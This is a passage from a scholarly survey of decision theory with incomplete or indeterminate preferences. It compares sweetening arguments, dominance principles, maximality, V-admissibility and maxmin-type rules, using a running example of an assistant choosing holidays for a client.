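Hare argues that the dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box and that the chooser knows of no reason to take the other. Bales and colleagues reply that reasons don't add up item by item. In their counterexample, a charity offers someone whose house has burnt down a choice of two boxes. One holds a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and a coin toss decides which voucher goes in which box. The charity also adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin lands heads, a suit to both boxes. On heads, the left-hand box contains the casual voucher and a suit, which this person wants far more than any other combination, so they should take that box. But each box has the same chance of containing each voucher and the suit, and only the right-hand one has the dollar, so Hare's reasoning favours the wrong box.

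This is a good objection to counting reasons separately, but it doesn't affect unanimity. A candidate utility function scores whole outcomes, so it can give the casual voucher a much higher value when a suit comes with it. The left-hand box can then have the higher expected value under every candidate.

In another argument, Hare swaps the two outcomes of lottery 2 to get lottery 3, which yields A on heads and B on tails. Lottery 1 is better than lottery 3 in both states. If the swap makes no difference to the agent, lottery 1 must also be better than lottery 2.

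Bales and colleagues deny that only the probabilities matter. They compare Hare's case, which has two boxes, with one in which a single closed box can be taken with or without the dollar. With a single box, the dollar improves the result whatever is inside, so statewise dominance requires taking the dollar. In Hare's case the probabilities are the same, but the dollar doesn't improve the result in any state.

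Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, try to prove that the swap makes no difference. They begin with outcomes that the agent can rank. Let D be a ruined holiday, worth (−5, −5), which is worse than A and B on both candidates. Surely the agent doesn't care whether it gets A on heads and D on tails or the reverse, and the same goes for B and D. Now take three equally likely states and four lotteries:

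| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | D |
| G2 | D | B | A |
| G3 | B | D | A |
| G4 | B | A | D |

G1 and G2 yield the same outcome in state 2 and swap A and D in the other two states. The sure-thing principle requires the agent to ignore states in which two options yield the same outcome, so it should be indifferent between G1 and G2. G2 and G3 differ only by a swap of B and D, and G3 and G4 only by a swap of A and D, so transitivity makes the agent indifferent between G1 and G4. G1 and G4 both yield D in state 3 and swap A and B in the other two states. Ignoring state 3, the agent must be indifferent to swapping A and B, even though it cannot rank them.

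Anyone who declines the bonus must therefore give up transitivity, the sure-thing principle or indifference between A and D. The sure-thing principle has had critics since Maurice Allais described common preferences that violate it, though Francis and Gustafsson think those preferences are irrational on other grounds. Giving up indifference between A and D seems worse, because the agent would then care which side of a fair coin brings a good holiday and which a ruined one, despite having no trouble comparing the two holidays.

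Bales and colleagues also object that Hare's requirement depends on perfectly even odds. Suppose a die roll decides, so that the box with the dollar contains A only on a six and B otherwise. The dollar still seems as good a reason as before, but the two boxes no longer offer the same chances, and Hare's theory, prospectism, permits either. It permits any option that has the highest expected utility on some complete ranking that respects the agent's preferences. The gap between A and B can be arbitrarily large on such a ranking compared with the value of a dollar, so even a slight imbalance in the odds can outweigh the dollar.

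With a fixed candidate set, the requirement is less fragile. Suppose lottery 1 yields A+ with probability p and B+ otherwise, while lottery 2 yields B with probability p and A otherwise. On candidate 1, lottery 1 is worth 10p + 1 and lottery 2 is worth 10(1 − p), so lottery 1 is better when p is above 0.45. On candidate 2, lottery 1 is better when p is below 0.55. Unanimity therefore requires choosing lottery 1, which carries the bonus, whenever p is between 0.45 and 0.55. Stochastic dominance requires it only when p is 0.5, because it uses the ranking of the outcomes and not the sizes of the gaps between them.

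### The argument from full information

An agent that declines the bonus can argue that it would have no preference for lottery 1's result once it knew how the coin had landed, so it seems free to have no preference now.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that agents can't always adopt the attitudes of their informed selves. Suppose one lottery yields A+ on heads and A on tails, and another yields the reverse. The agent should be indifferent between the lotteries before the coin lands, even though it knows that it won't be indifferent between the results afterward, because one of them will include the better room. Or suppose an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, and a bet wins 10 or loses 20. The agent shouldn't bet, even though it knows that its informed self would prefer one of the two bets to not betting. Deference makes sense when the agent knows which option its informed self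 would prefer. Someone who extends it to an absence of preference has to explain why that attitude carries over when the attitudes in these examples don't, and Francis and Gustafsson find no good explanation.

Hare developed a theory that does defer in this way, called deferentialism, but rejected it in favour of prospectism. Deferentialism lets the agent evaluate each state with a different function. If the agent uses candidate 2 for heads and candidate 1 for tails, lottery 2 is worth 10 and lottery 1 is worth 1, so lottery 2 is permissible. Lederman shows that this freedom causes trouble in much simpler cases. It would let Mira turn down a toss that wins her a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses her one on tails, because she can use a function that assigns matchsticks little value for heads and one that assigns them great value for tails.

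Complementary dominance also gives an odd result when each gamble involves only one kind of good. In Lederman's example, Mira can play one of two coin-toss games. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, for an average of zero. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails, for an average gain of one marble. If she values each good in proportion to its quantity and doesn't mind risk, the first game is worth nothing to her and the second is worth a marble. But complementary dominance permits her to choose the first, because she cannot rank the two results on heads and doesn't prefer four marbles to four matchsticks on tails.

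The argument from full information is weakest when the agent is ignorant of settled values. If the client is either a mountain person or a city person, an assistant with full information would know which, and would prefer one of the two results in each state. Complementary dominance then doesn't permit declining, and lottery 1 is worth 6 and the other lottery 5 whichever candidate is right. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends declining only for someone who knows that the outcomes are on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. In her view, someone who leaves open that one outcome is better, or that they are equal, should generally take the bonus.

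### The primacy of final outcomes

Schoenfield's own argument is that people calculate expected values only because they want good outcomes and don't know which option will bring them. She says a theory has an "expected-value fetish" if it requires one option even when people are certain that neither will bring about a better outcome than the other. She compares such a theory to a doctor who recommends spinach over kale while knowing that neither is healthier.

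In Schoenfield's example, a donor can fund either fifty extra meals a day for homeless people or an arts programme in a low-income school, and the two are on a par. One charity's office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and would welcome a lift. Unanimity requires the donor to drive east, because every function gives some value to helping the traveller and the chances of reaching each charity are equal. She holds that the donor may go either way, since the result of going east won't be better than the result of going west.

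Doody presses a harder version of this objection in *Parity, prospects, and predominance*. Prospectism can require an option that is certain to be no better than the alternative and might be worse. With three equally likely states, the numbers can look like this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | (11, 1) | (0, 10) | (10, 0) | (7, 3.67) |
| Second option | (10.5, 0.5) | (11.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 10.5) | (7.5, 4.17) |

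In state 1, the second option gives a worse result than the first according to both candidate utility functions, and in states 2 and 3 the agent cannot rank the two options' results. Unanimity still requires the agent to choose the second option.

Francis and Gustafsson show that preferring any option that is worse in no state and better in at least one leads to a cycle. Let the first lottery yield A+, B and A in three equally likely states, the second A, A+ and B, and the third B, A and A+. The first beats the second in state 1, the second beats the third in state 2, and the third beats the first in state 3. In each comparison, the agent cannot rank the outcomes in the other two states. It would therefore prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, although all three give the same chances of the same outcomes.

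In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden identifies the same error more widely. The strong Pareto principle favours an option that is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Many writers replace "at least as good" with "not worse", which produces cycles when some things are on a par. Complementary dominance avoids the cycle because it only permits options and never requires a preference. Its defenders still need a reason to treat states without a preference as neutral, and it must be one that does not also justify the stronger principle. Bales and colleagues find that stronger principle attractive too, though their argument doesn't rely on it.

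Francis and Gustafsson agree that final outcomes are what matter, but they think an agent should consider what makes an outcome attractive, not only whether it wins overall. In their example, someone cannot rank a better-paid career as a lawyer against a more fulfilling one as a poet, and one of two lotteries over these careers adds a dollar to the salary. Both lotteries offer the same chances of fulfilment, but that one has expected pay a dollar higher, so everything the person cares about either favours it or is neutral. The same reasoning applies to the two holiday lotteries. On candidate 1, lottery 1 gains 11 on heads and loses 9 on tails, and on candidate 2 it loses 9 on heads and gains 11 on tails. Checking only whether each state has an overall winner ignores these differences.

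This seems the better account of the bonus, since the extra value is in the outcomes themselves and isn't produced by averaging. But it also counts against Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson imagine a job that offers a choice between $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a fair coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts would presumably prefer the fixed offer, even if they couldn't rank it against either of the other packages. That preference violates Negative Dominance. Lederman proved that Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes.

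A defender of Negative Dominance can still take Hare's bonus, so the argument over the two boxes doesn't settle whether to accept the principle. Tarsney and colleagues find a case involving more than one person where Negative Dominance conflicts with improving everyone's prospects. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable. In the first lottery, a coin toss determines which of two people gets the artist's life and which gets the banker's. The second lottery gives both people a slightly better artist's life on heads and the banker's life on tails. Each person's prospects are better under the second lottery, but none of its outcomes is better overall than any outcome of the first. Tarsney and colleagues consider rejecting Negative Dominance the most natural response for people who believe in incomparability, especially if they understand it as indeterminacy between several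 complete rankings.

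## Rules that decide only where the candidates agree

An agent whose values are indeterminate between several rankings can still prefer one option to another when all the rankings agree. If it has only these preferences, no candidate utility function ever outweighs another, but many pairs of options stay unranked. The agent then needs a rule for choosing among unranked options, and the main proposals are maximality and V-admissibility.

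### Preferences as agreement

A multi-utility representation describes an agent's preferences with a set of utility functions. Lottery p is at least as good as lottery q if p's expected utility is at least as high on every function, and the agent prefers p if it is also higher on at least one.

Dubra and colleagues proved that preferences have such a representation exactly when they are transitive, satisfy independence and continuity, and count every lottery as at least as good as itself. The usual definition of continuity fails without completeness. A trip worth (5, 6) ranks between trips worth (10, 10) and (0, 0), but no mixture of the better and worse trips is exactly as good as the middle one, because every mixture has the same value under both candidates. The theorem instead requires that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences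 converge, then the first limit is at least as good as the second. The outcomes must also form a compact metric space, as any finite list does.

Insua (1990), in *On the Foundations of Decision Making under Partial Information*, proves a version for finite lists of outcomes, and the proof shows where the functions come from. Each lottery is a list of probabilities, and independence makes the comparison of p with q depend only on the difference p minus q. This difference is favourable if p is at least as good as q. Adding two favourable differences, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives a vector in a favourable direction, so the favourable directions form a cone. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Flat surfaces through the origin then mark out the cone, and one number per outcome describes each surface. Those numbers are a utility function, because p minus q lies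 on the cone's side of the surface exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility as q on that function. If the preferences are complete, a single surface is enough.

The preferences don't determine the set of functions uniquely. Adding positive multiples of the functions, constants or weighted mixtures to the set leaves every preference unchanged. The two holiday candidates therefore represent the same preferences with or without their mixtures, even though adding the mixtures can change which options are V-admissible.

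### How the two rules differ

Maximality permits an option if, for every alternative, some candidate gives the option at least as high a value. The candidate can differ from one alternative to the next. V-admissibility permits an option if a single candidate gives it at least as high a value as every alternative, so every V-admissible option is also maximal. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, notes the same relation between the corresponding rules for sets of probabilities, where V-admissibility's counterpart is called E-admissibility. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares those rules with several others.

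Maximality permits the lakeside town (Z) because it beats the city (Y) on candidate 1 and the mountains (X) on candidate 2, but V-admissibility excludes it because it is not best on either candidate. The table also includes the coin toss between the mountains and the city (C), and the case where the lakeside town is worth 6 on each candidate.

| Menu | Maximality permits | V-admissibility permits, two candidates only | V-admissibility permits, all mixtures added |
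|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z at (4, 4) | X, Y, Z | X, Y | X, Y |
| X, Y, Z at (4, 4) and C | X, Y, C | X, Y | X, Y, C |
| X, Y and Z at (6, 6) | X, Y, Z | X, Y | X, Y, Z |
| X, Y, Z at (6, 6) and C | X, Y, Z | X, Y | X, Y, Z |

Once the toss is available, maximality excludes the lakeside town at (4, 4), because the toss is worth 5 on both candidates. V-admissibility with all mixtures had already excluded it without the toss. With a finite menu and finitely many candidates, some lottery over the menu beats an option on every candidate exactly when no weighting of the candidates ranks that option best. V-admissibility with all mixtures therefore judges options as if every lottery over the menu were available, whereas maximality considers only the lotteries that are on the menu. The two rules agree for an agent that can randomise as it likes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues found an exception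 among infinite sets of probabilities that omit part of their boundary, where comparing options in pairs may fail to reject one that no member of the set ranks best.

Both rules, as defined here, can permit giving up value on one candidate for no gain on any other. Suppose the mountain trip could include a stop at a museum, worth 1 on candidate 2 and 0 on candidate 1. On candidate 1, the mountain trip is then equally best with or without the stop, so both rules permit leaving it out. Insua avoids this by rejecting an option if another is at least as good on every candidate and better on at least one, and recommends choosing among the V-admissible options that remain.

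### Levi's case for V-admissibility

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, imagines two leaders who must agree on what to do about the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first, then a phased withdrawal, then cutting and running, and Tony has the opposite ranking. Levi says that if they have no time for further inquiry, they should treat both evaluations as permissible and choose an option that is best on some permissible evaluation. If the phased withdrawal falls less than halfway from worst to best on both evaluations, no weighting of them ranks it first. Levi calls it "second worst" and says they may not choose it. George and Tony disagree about probabilities, not about what the outcomes are worth, but Levi applies the same test to conflicting utilities.

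The lakeside town at (4, 4) is second worst in this sense. Levi also treats being second worst as necessary for exclusion, which is true only in symmetrical cases. A trip worth (6, 1) is more than halfway up on candidate 1, so it is not second worst. But it beats the mountains only if candidate 1 has a weight below 0.2, and the city only if that weight is above 0.6, so no weighting ranks it first. A trip competing with the mountains and the city ranks first or ties for first under some weighting exactly when its two values add up to at least 10.

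Levi argues that the set should include the mixtures because it should rule out as little as possible. When George and Tony share utilities, every weighted average of their evaluations preserves everything they agree on. Excluding some of the averages would mean taking a position that neither of them has defended. Levi generally prefers weak standards of rationality for the same reason, but he thinks maximality is too weak because it permits an option that is not best on any acceptable evaluation. Teddy Seidenfeld, Jay Kadane and Mark Schervish accept the admissibility test but don't require the set to include every mixture. They proved that when two people differ over both probabilities and utilities, no proper average of their expected utilities preserves all their agreements. Levi responds by mixing the probabilities and the utilities separately, then using every pairing of the results.

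How convincing this is depends on why the agent has a set of utility functions. Insua reasons that an agent that knew the right function would choose the option it ranks best, so the final choice should be best on some function in the set. On its own, this argument rules out too much. An assistant who knew the client's tastes would never book a lakeside town worth (6, 6), but an assistant who thinks the two candidate functions equally likely should book it, because the mountains and the city then have an expected value of only 5. Adding mixtures of the functions to the set fixes this, since each mixture corresponds to probabilities the assistant might reasonably hold. No probabilities would justify booking a town worth (4, 4), so the case against it is strong when the assistant has a set only because it doesn't know the client's tastes.

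The case is weaker when the candidates belong to two clients who travel together. The lakeside town gives each of them 4, while each of the two V-admissible trips gives one of them nothing. A weighted sum doesn't measure how evenly the benefits are shared, so even though no weighted sum ranks the town first, that doesn't show that booking it would be unfair.

### A second criterion

V-admissibility often leaves several options, and Levi allows the agent to choose among them by a second criterion, such as security, which favours the option with the best worst case. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* accordingly treats Levi's condition as necessary for a rational choice but not sufficient. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) instead describes Levi as permitting any V-admissible option. The two descriptions are compatible if the agent may adopt a second criterion but doesn't have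 to.

Suppose the agent includes all the mixtures and measures security by the lowest expected utility. If the lakeside town is at (6, 6), all three trips pass the first stage, and the town then wins on security. If the town is at (4, 4), it fails the first stage, even though it has the best worst case of the three. That leaves the mountains and the city, which tie on security at 0.

Using the stages in this order makes the choice depend on options the agent doesn't take. If only the mountains and the lakeside town at (4, 4) are available, both are V-admissible and security selects the town. Adding the city makes the town inadmissible, so the agent may now choose the mountains.

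### Sen's case for maximality

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen denies that good reasoning has to identify a best option. His lecture *Reason and Justice* (2016) describes Ashraf, who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may reason as far as he can and conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. He can still rank both above many others, such as the destruction of all of Iraq. His reasoning then supports choosing one of the two without determining which one.

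Sen separates "assertive" incompleteness, which remains after all the reasoning is done, from "tentative" incompleteness, which more information or thought might remove. Even when incompleteness is tentative, people may have to choose before they have finished judging, which Sen (1997) calls "decisional inescapability" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. In the old story, Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it can't work out which is better, when it should have eaten from either.

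These examples count against demanding a best option, but they don't favour maximality over V-admissibility, which also permits either haystack. The two rules disagree about options like the lakeside town. A defender of maximality can ask a critic which trip the assistant should have booked instead, since the mountains are worse on candidate 2 and the city is worse on candidate 1. Levi can reply only that the assistant should have booked one or the other. If a coin toss between them is available, the critic can name the toss, and maximality then excludes the town too. Maximality therefore seems right for an agent that really cannot randomise, or whose clients would refuse to let a coin decide. Anyone who accepts Negative Dominance will object to preferring the toss, but that objection applies to both rules.

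Maximality also handles combined menus more consistently. Sen's property γ requires that an option permitted from each of two menus also be permitted when the menus are merged. *Optimization and Beyond* illustrates it with a university teacher who is among the best in classical logic and among the best in non-classical logic, and must therefore be among the best logic teachers. Maximality satisfies the condition because an option that nothing beats on either menu remains unbeaten when they are merged. V-admissibility violates it, since the lakeside town is permissible against the mountains alone and against the city alone (with or without mixtures), but not against both. Levi accepts this result and concludes that comparisons between pairs of options can't settle what an agent may choose.

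*Optimization and Beyond* objects that maximality makes hard choices disappear. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a prisoner in a Nazi camp must decide which of her two children will live. Neither option is better, so both are maximal. If being maximal is enough to justify a choice, Sophie can justify choosing either child, and by the paper's definition she isn't facing a hard choice.

The paper generalises the objection with a principle about adding options. If a menu presents no hard choice, and neither does choosing between a new option and any option selected from that menu, then adding the new option shouldn't create a hard choice. Maximality implies that no pair presents a hard choice, because at least one option in any pair is not worse than the other. Any finite menu can be built up from a pair by adding one option at a time, so maximality and the principle together imply that no finite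 menu presents a hard choice.

The same argument would work against V-admissibility if being V-admissible were enough to justify a choice, since every finite menu contains a V-admissible option. The argument also relies on the assumption that a permissible choice isn't hard. Sen says that reasoning alone cannot select among maximal options, so a defender can hold that Sophie may save either child but has no decisive reason to save one rather than the other.

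### When the set is wide

The main complaint about both rules is that they permit too many options when the set of candidates is wide. Maximality rejects one option in favour of another only if every candidate ranks the other higher. If ten candidates ranked two options independently at random, the chance that all ten agreed would be 1 in 512. Plausible candidates agree far more often, since most of them rank, for example, a dry bed above a flooded one.

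If the set contains both a function v and its negative, −v, no option beats another on every candidate, so maximality permits the whole menu. V-admissibility also permits the whole menu if the set includes all mixtures, because an even mixture of v and −v gives every option the value 0 and so ranks them all equal best. Without the mixtures, V-admissibility still excludes any option that no listed candidate ranks best.

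The rules also ignore how plausible each candidate is. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the client wants mountains. The mountains then have an expected value of 9.9 and the city 0.1, but both rules still permit the city when applied to the two candidates without their probabilities. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* warns against pooling the functions of every moral theory that an agent considers possible, because V-admissibility would then permit whatever is best on any of them, even a theory that the agent thinks almost certainly false.

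The complaint has a good answer when the agent's values are themselves indeterminate. Bales compares this case to a paint sample that counts as red on some ways of making the word "red" precise but not on others. An option may likewise be permissible on only some ways of making the agent's values precise. Bales suggests that such an option seems immune to neutral criticism, since a critic would have to favour one way over another. A permissive rule then describes the agent's situation correctly. This answer doesn't help the assistant who is 99% sure, because a critic can point to the evidence.

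An agent can make the rules exclude more acts by dropping the less plausible candidates. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives a reason to think that some sets are too wide from the start. A theory that only ranks acts can place giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it cannot represent the second act as slightly worse than the first and the third as far worse. Hardly anyone believes such a theory. If a rule seems too permissive, the agent may have built the set without using some of their own judgements about the size of the differences.

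The drawback is that the boundary of the set can determine the choice. If candidate 1's weight may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, both rules permit the mountains and the city. If it must lie between 0.55 and 0.7, the mountains are worth at least 5.5 on every mixture and the city at most 4.5, so both rules require the mountains. An agent that can defend the second range but not the first has learned something about its values, but if it adopts the second range because it wants an answer, it has chosen the mountains and presented that choice as a restriction on weights.

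Levi's security test is one tie-breaker, with the drawback already described. Another is to maximise a single weighted sum that gives every candidate some weight. Dubra and colleagues point out that this always selects a maximal option. But the weighted sum also ranks every pair the agent had left unranked, and no one can tell from the sum which pairs those were. An agent with no basis for choosing weights then relies on them whenever the candidates disagree.

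Picking arbitrarily avoids any such commitment. In a single choice between the mountains and the city, tossing a coin amounts to taking C. Over several choices, though, picks that are each permissible can together leave the agent worse off by every candidate utility function, so some philosophers propose rules, such as Caprice, that apply to whole sequences of choices.

**Asking someone.** If the client has settled tastes, the assistant can ask which trip they prefer. Suppose asking lowers the value of the outcome by 1 on either candidate, and the client then gets the preferred trip. Asking is worth (9, 9), which beats the toss and the lakeside town on both candidates, even if the town is worth (6, 6). But neither rule requires asking, because booking the mountains at once is worth 10 on candidate 1 and so is still permitted by both. With only the two original candidates, V-admissibility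 even forbids asking, because each candidate ranks an immediate booking higher. Adding the mixtures makes asking permissible, and it is the best option whenever candidate 1's weight is between 0.1 and 0.9. An assistant that ought to check with the client therefore needs a separate instruction to do so.

Asking also works only for what Sen calls tentative incompleteness. Two clients with opposite tastes will give conflicting answers, and a client whose values are indeterminate may have no answer. The more candidates the assistant keeps, the more often it will have to interrupt people, including some who can't help.

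## Rules that rank every option: maxmin, regret and averages

An assistant that has to book today and has nobody to ask needs a rule that decides even when the candidates disagree. The usual method is to give each option a single score. The table applies six such rules to the mountains (X), the city (Y), the lakeside town (Z) and the coin toss between the mountains and the city (C). EUᵢ(L) is the expected utility of option L under candidate i.

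| Rule | Score of option L | X | Y | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | lowest EUᵢ(L) over the candidates | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Expected worst case | average, over L's outcomes, of each outcome's lowest candidate value | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Hurwicz, with weight α on the worst case | α · lowest EUᵢ(L) + (1 − α) · highest EUᵢ(L) | 10(1 − α) | 10(1 − α) | 4 | 5 |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | largest gap, over the candidates, between the best EUᵢ on the menu and EUᵢ(L) | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
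| Average with equal weights | ½ · EU₁(L) + ½ · EU₂(L) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Nash bargaining, disagreement point (0, 0) | EU₁(L) · EU₂(L) | 0 | 0 | 16 | 25 |

Only expected worst case ranks the lakeside town above the toss. It takes the lowest value of each outcome before averaging over heads and tails, so the toss scores 0, because (10, 0) and (0, 10) both have a lowest value of 0. The other rules average over the coin first, which gives the toss the values (5, 5). An agent could also apply Hurwicz's rule, regret or the Nash product to each outcome before averaging over the coin. The toss would then score 10(1 − α), 10 or 0 respectively, just as the mountains and the city do. The order makes no difference to the average rule.

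### Maxmin and the preference for mixing

The economist Fabio Maccheroni worked out which preferences over lotteries fit maxmin. In the representation that Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, describes, the agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when

minᵤ E_p[u] ≥ minᵤ E_q[u],

where u runs over a set of utility functions and E_p[u] is the expected value of u under p.

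Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, lists the axioms behind this. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and some outcome must be at least as good as every lottery. Two further axioms replace independence. The mixing axiom requires that if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it finds any mixture of them at least as good as either. Best-outcome independence requires that mixing each of two lotteries with the best outcome in the same proportion never changes which one the agent prefers.

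Suppose the best outcome is a trip to an alpine city, worth 10 on both candidate utility functions. If this trip replaces each of the four options with probability ½, their lowest expected utilities change from 0, 0, 4 and 5 to 5, 5, 7 and 7.5. The order stays the same because every figure halves and rises by 5. Mixing with other outcomes can reverse the order. The agent prefers the lakeside town to the mountains (4 against 0). But if each is mixed evenly with the city from the original four options, the lakeside town becomes (2, 7), with a lowest figure of 2, and the mountains become the coin toss, with a lowest figure of 5.

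Best-outcome independence also requires all the functions in Maccheroni's representation to give the best outcome the same value. Suppose instead that the alpine city were worth 10 on candidate 1 and 20 on candidate 2. Mixing it evenly with the mountains would give (10, 10), and mixing it evenly with the lakeside town would give (7, 12). Maxmin would now favour the mixture with the mountains, so the axiom would fail.

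According to Cerreia-Vioglio, a pessimist may prefer a coin toss between two trips to either trip because they expect whichever one they book to be the wrong one. The toss could also produce the wrong trip, but it leaves the right one possible. This reasoning treats the situation as if an opponent sees the booking and picks the candidate that makes it look worst, but has to pick before the coin lands. That may be a sensible precaution for an assistant with no idea how likely each candidate is. But an assistant that thinks the client is somewhat more likely to be a mountain person is more likely to please the client by booking the mountains than by tossing a fair coin.

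Cerreia-Vioglio proves that complete, transitive and suitably continuous preferences that satisfy the mixing axiom have a worst-case representation, even without the two axioms about a best outcome. The agent acts as if it computed a lottery's expected utility on many functions, adjusted each figure by an increasing transformation specific to that function, and took the lowest result. Maxmin is the special case in which the agent leaves some functions' figures unchanged and ignores the other functions. Nehring (2016) points out that a representation theorem compactly redescribes a class of behaviour and doesn't explain it. So the theorem doesn't show that everyone who likes mixing is worried about a set of functions.

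People do not reliably like mixing lotteries. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho reviewed nine studies and added their own experiments, for a total of twenty experiments. According to Cerreia-Vioglio, in almost all of them people cared whether two lotteries were mixed, but most of the departures from indifference were consistent with the mixing axiom in only half.

*An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment in which most subjects turned down a mixture that would have protected them against an unknown mix of colours. They could bet $10 on white, from an urn with 49 white balls and 51 red ones, or on green or yellow, from an urn with 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Before betting, they would see two draws from the unknown urn, and they had to say in advance how they would bet after each result. Green-then-yellow is as likely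 as yellow-then-green, so someone who bets on green after one of these results and yellow after the other wins half the time when the draws differ, whatever is in the urn. White wins only 49% of the time, yet 17 of the 27 subjects bet on white after both results.

Maxmin over the possible contents of the urn forbids that choice, just as maxmin over the two holiday candidates forbids taking the lakeside town when the toss is available. The sample is small, the task was complicated, and the subjects were unsure about probabilities rather than values. Still, 15 of those 17 said they would also have bet on white without the two draws, which suggests they were following the same cautious instinct in both cases, one that maxmin doesn't capture.

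Maxmin can also be derived from a rule for handling doubt. Cerreia-Vioglio (2016), in *Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences*, describes such a derivation by Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler for agents with a set of probabilities. The agent starts with the comparisons it is sure of and extends them to a complete ranking without changing any of them. Whenever it isn't sure that an uncertain option is at least as good as a constant one, it ranks the constant one as at least as good. Under some standard conditions, the complete ranking must be maxmin.

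The same reasoning works for candidate utility functions if the candidates agree on the value of enough outcomes. The agent would take a trip worth (t, t) over the toss for any t above 5, and over the mountains for any t above 0. Each option's score is the t at which the agent switches, which is its lowest expected utility. Cerreia-Vioglio shows that weakening this caution allows less extreme rankings that still use the whole set.

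### Expected worst case and Hurwicz's rule

An agent that uses expected worst case behaves like an agent with a single utility function, w(x) = minᵢ uᵢ(x). It therefore satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence. But w may match none of the candidates. In the holiday example, w assigns 0 to the mountains, 0 to the city and 4 to the lakeside town.

Expected worst case agrees with maxmin on sure outcomes. For lotteries, its score is never higher than maxmin's, and the two are equal whenever the same candidate gives the lowest value to every outcome. A toss between (10, 0) and (6, 2) scores 1 under both rules, because candidate 2 gives the lower value to both outcomes. When different candidates give the lowest values to different outcomes, the gap can be large. Expected worst case ranks the toss between the mountains and the city below a trip worth 0.1 on both candidates,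 although the toss is worth 5 on each.

The rule also depends on what counts as one outcome. If the client goes to the mountains this year and the city next year, and the values of the two holidays can be added, the holidays together are worth (10, 10) and score 10, although each scores 0 on its own.

Hurwicz's rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. The lakeside town scores 4 for any α, and the mountains score 10(1 − α), so the town ranks above the mountains only if α exceeds 0.6. The toss always scores 5. If α is below 0.5, the agent prefers each of the two trips in the toss to the toss itself, which violates the mixing axiom.

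With more than two candidates, the rule ignores every value between the highest and lowest. A trip worth 10 on nine candidates and 0 on the tenth scores the same as one worth 0 on nine and 10 on the tenth. Maxmin also ties these two trips. An agent could hardly defend this if it considered the ten candidates close to equally plausible. The agent must also choose α, which measures its pessimism, because the candidates don't determine it.

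### Cautious expected utility

Sometimes the candidates rank every sure outcome the same way and disagree only about risk. For example, a person may be certain that more money is better but unsure how much risk to accept for it. For this case, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, study a rule that converts every evaluation into money before taking the lowest. The certainty equivalent of a lottery p on a function v is the sure sum that v ranks as exactly as good as p:

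c(p, v) = v⁻¹(E_p[v])

The lottery's score is its lowest certainty equivalent over the set of utility functions. In one example, someone thinks that an even chance of $10,000 or nothing could be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500, and so would pay at most $3,500 for it. A sure $3,000 is worth $3,000 under every utility function, so caution lowers only the value of lotteries.

This asymmetry can reproduce a pattern of choices that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found. They asked people to choose between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so independence requires choosing the same prize in both. More than half of the 95 subjects took the sure $3,000 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second.

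The two functions −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8 are enough to produce this result. The 80% chance of $4,000 is worth about $2,904 on the first function and $3,026 on the second. The cautious agent uses the lower figure and takes the sure $3,000. In the second pair, both lotteries are worth least on x^0.8, about $535 for the chance of $4,000 and $530 for the chance of $3,000, so the agent chooses the chance of $4,000.

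The rule respects stochastic dominance over money. Suppose lottery p gives at least as high a chance as lottery q of reaching any given sum. Every function in the set assigns higher utility to more money, so under each one p has at least as high an expected utility as q, and therefore at least as high a certainty equivalent. The lowest certainty equivalent for p is then at least as high as the lowest for q. The rule also respects outcome dominance, for a similar reason. If the agent prefers a sure $3,000 to every prize in a lottery, then every prize is below $3,000, so the $3,000 has a higher utility than the lottery under every function.

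It is the agreement about sure sums that secures these results. Converting to money would not help the assistant with the holidays. If a unit of cash is worth 1 on both candidates, the mountains have certainty equivalents of 10 and 0, the lakeside town has 4 and 4, and the toss has 5 and 5. The lowest figures are the same as under maxmin, so the agent again prefers the town to both other trips and the toss to the town. (The conversion does remove the need for a common scale, since changing the unit or zero of a function doesn't change its certainty equivalents.)

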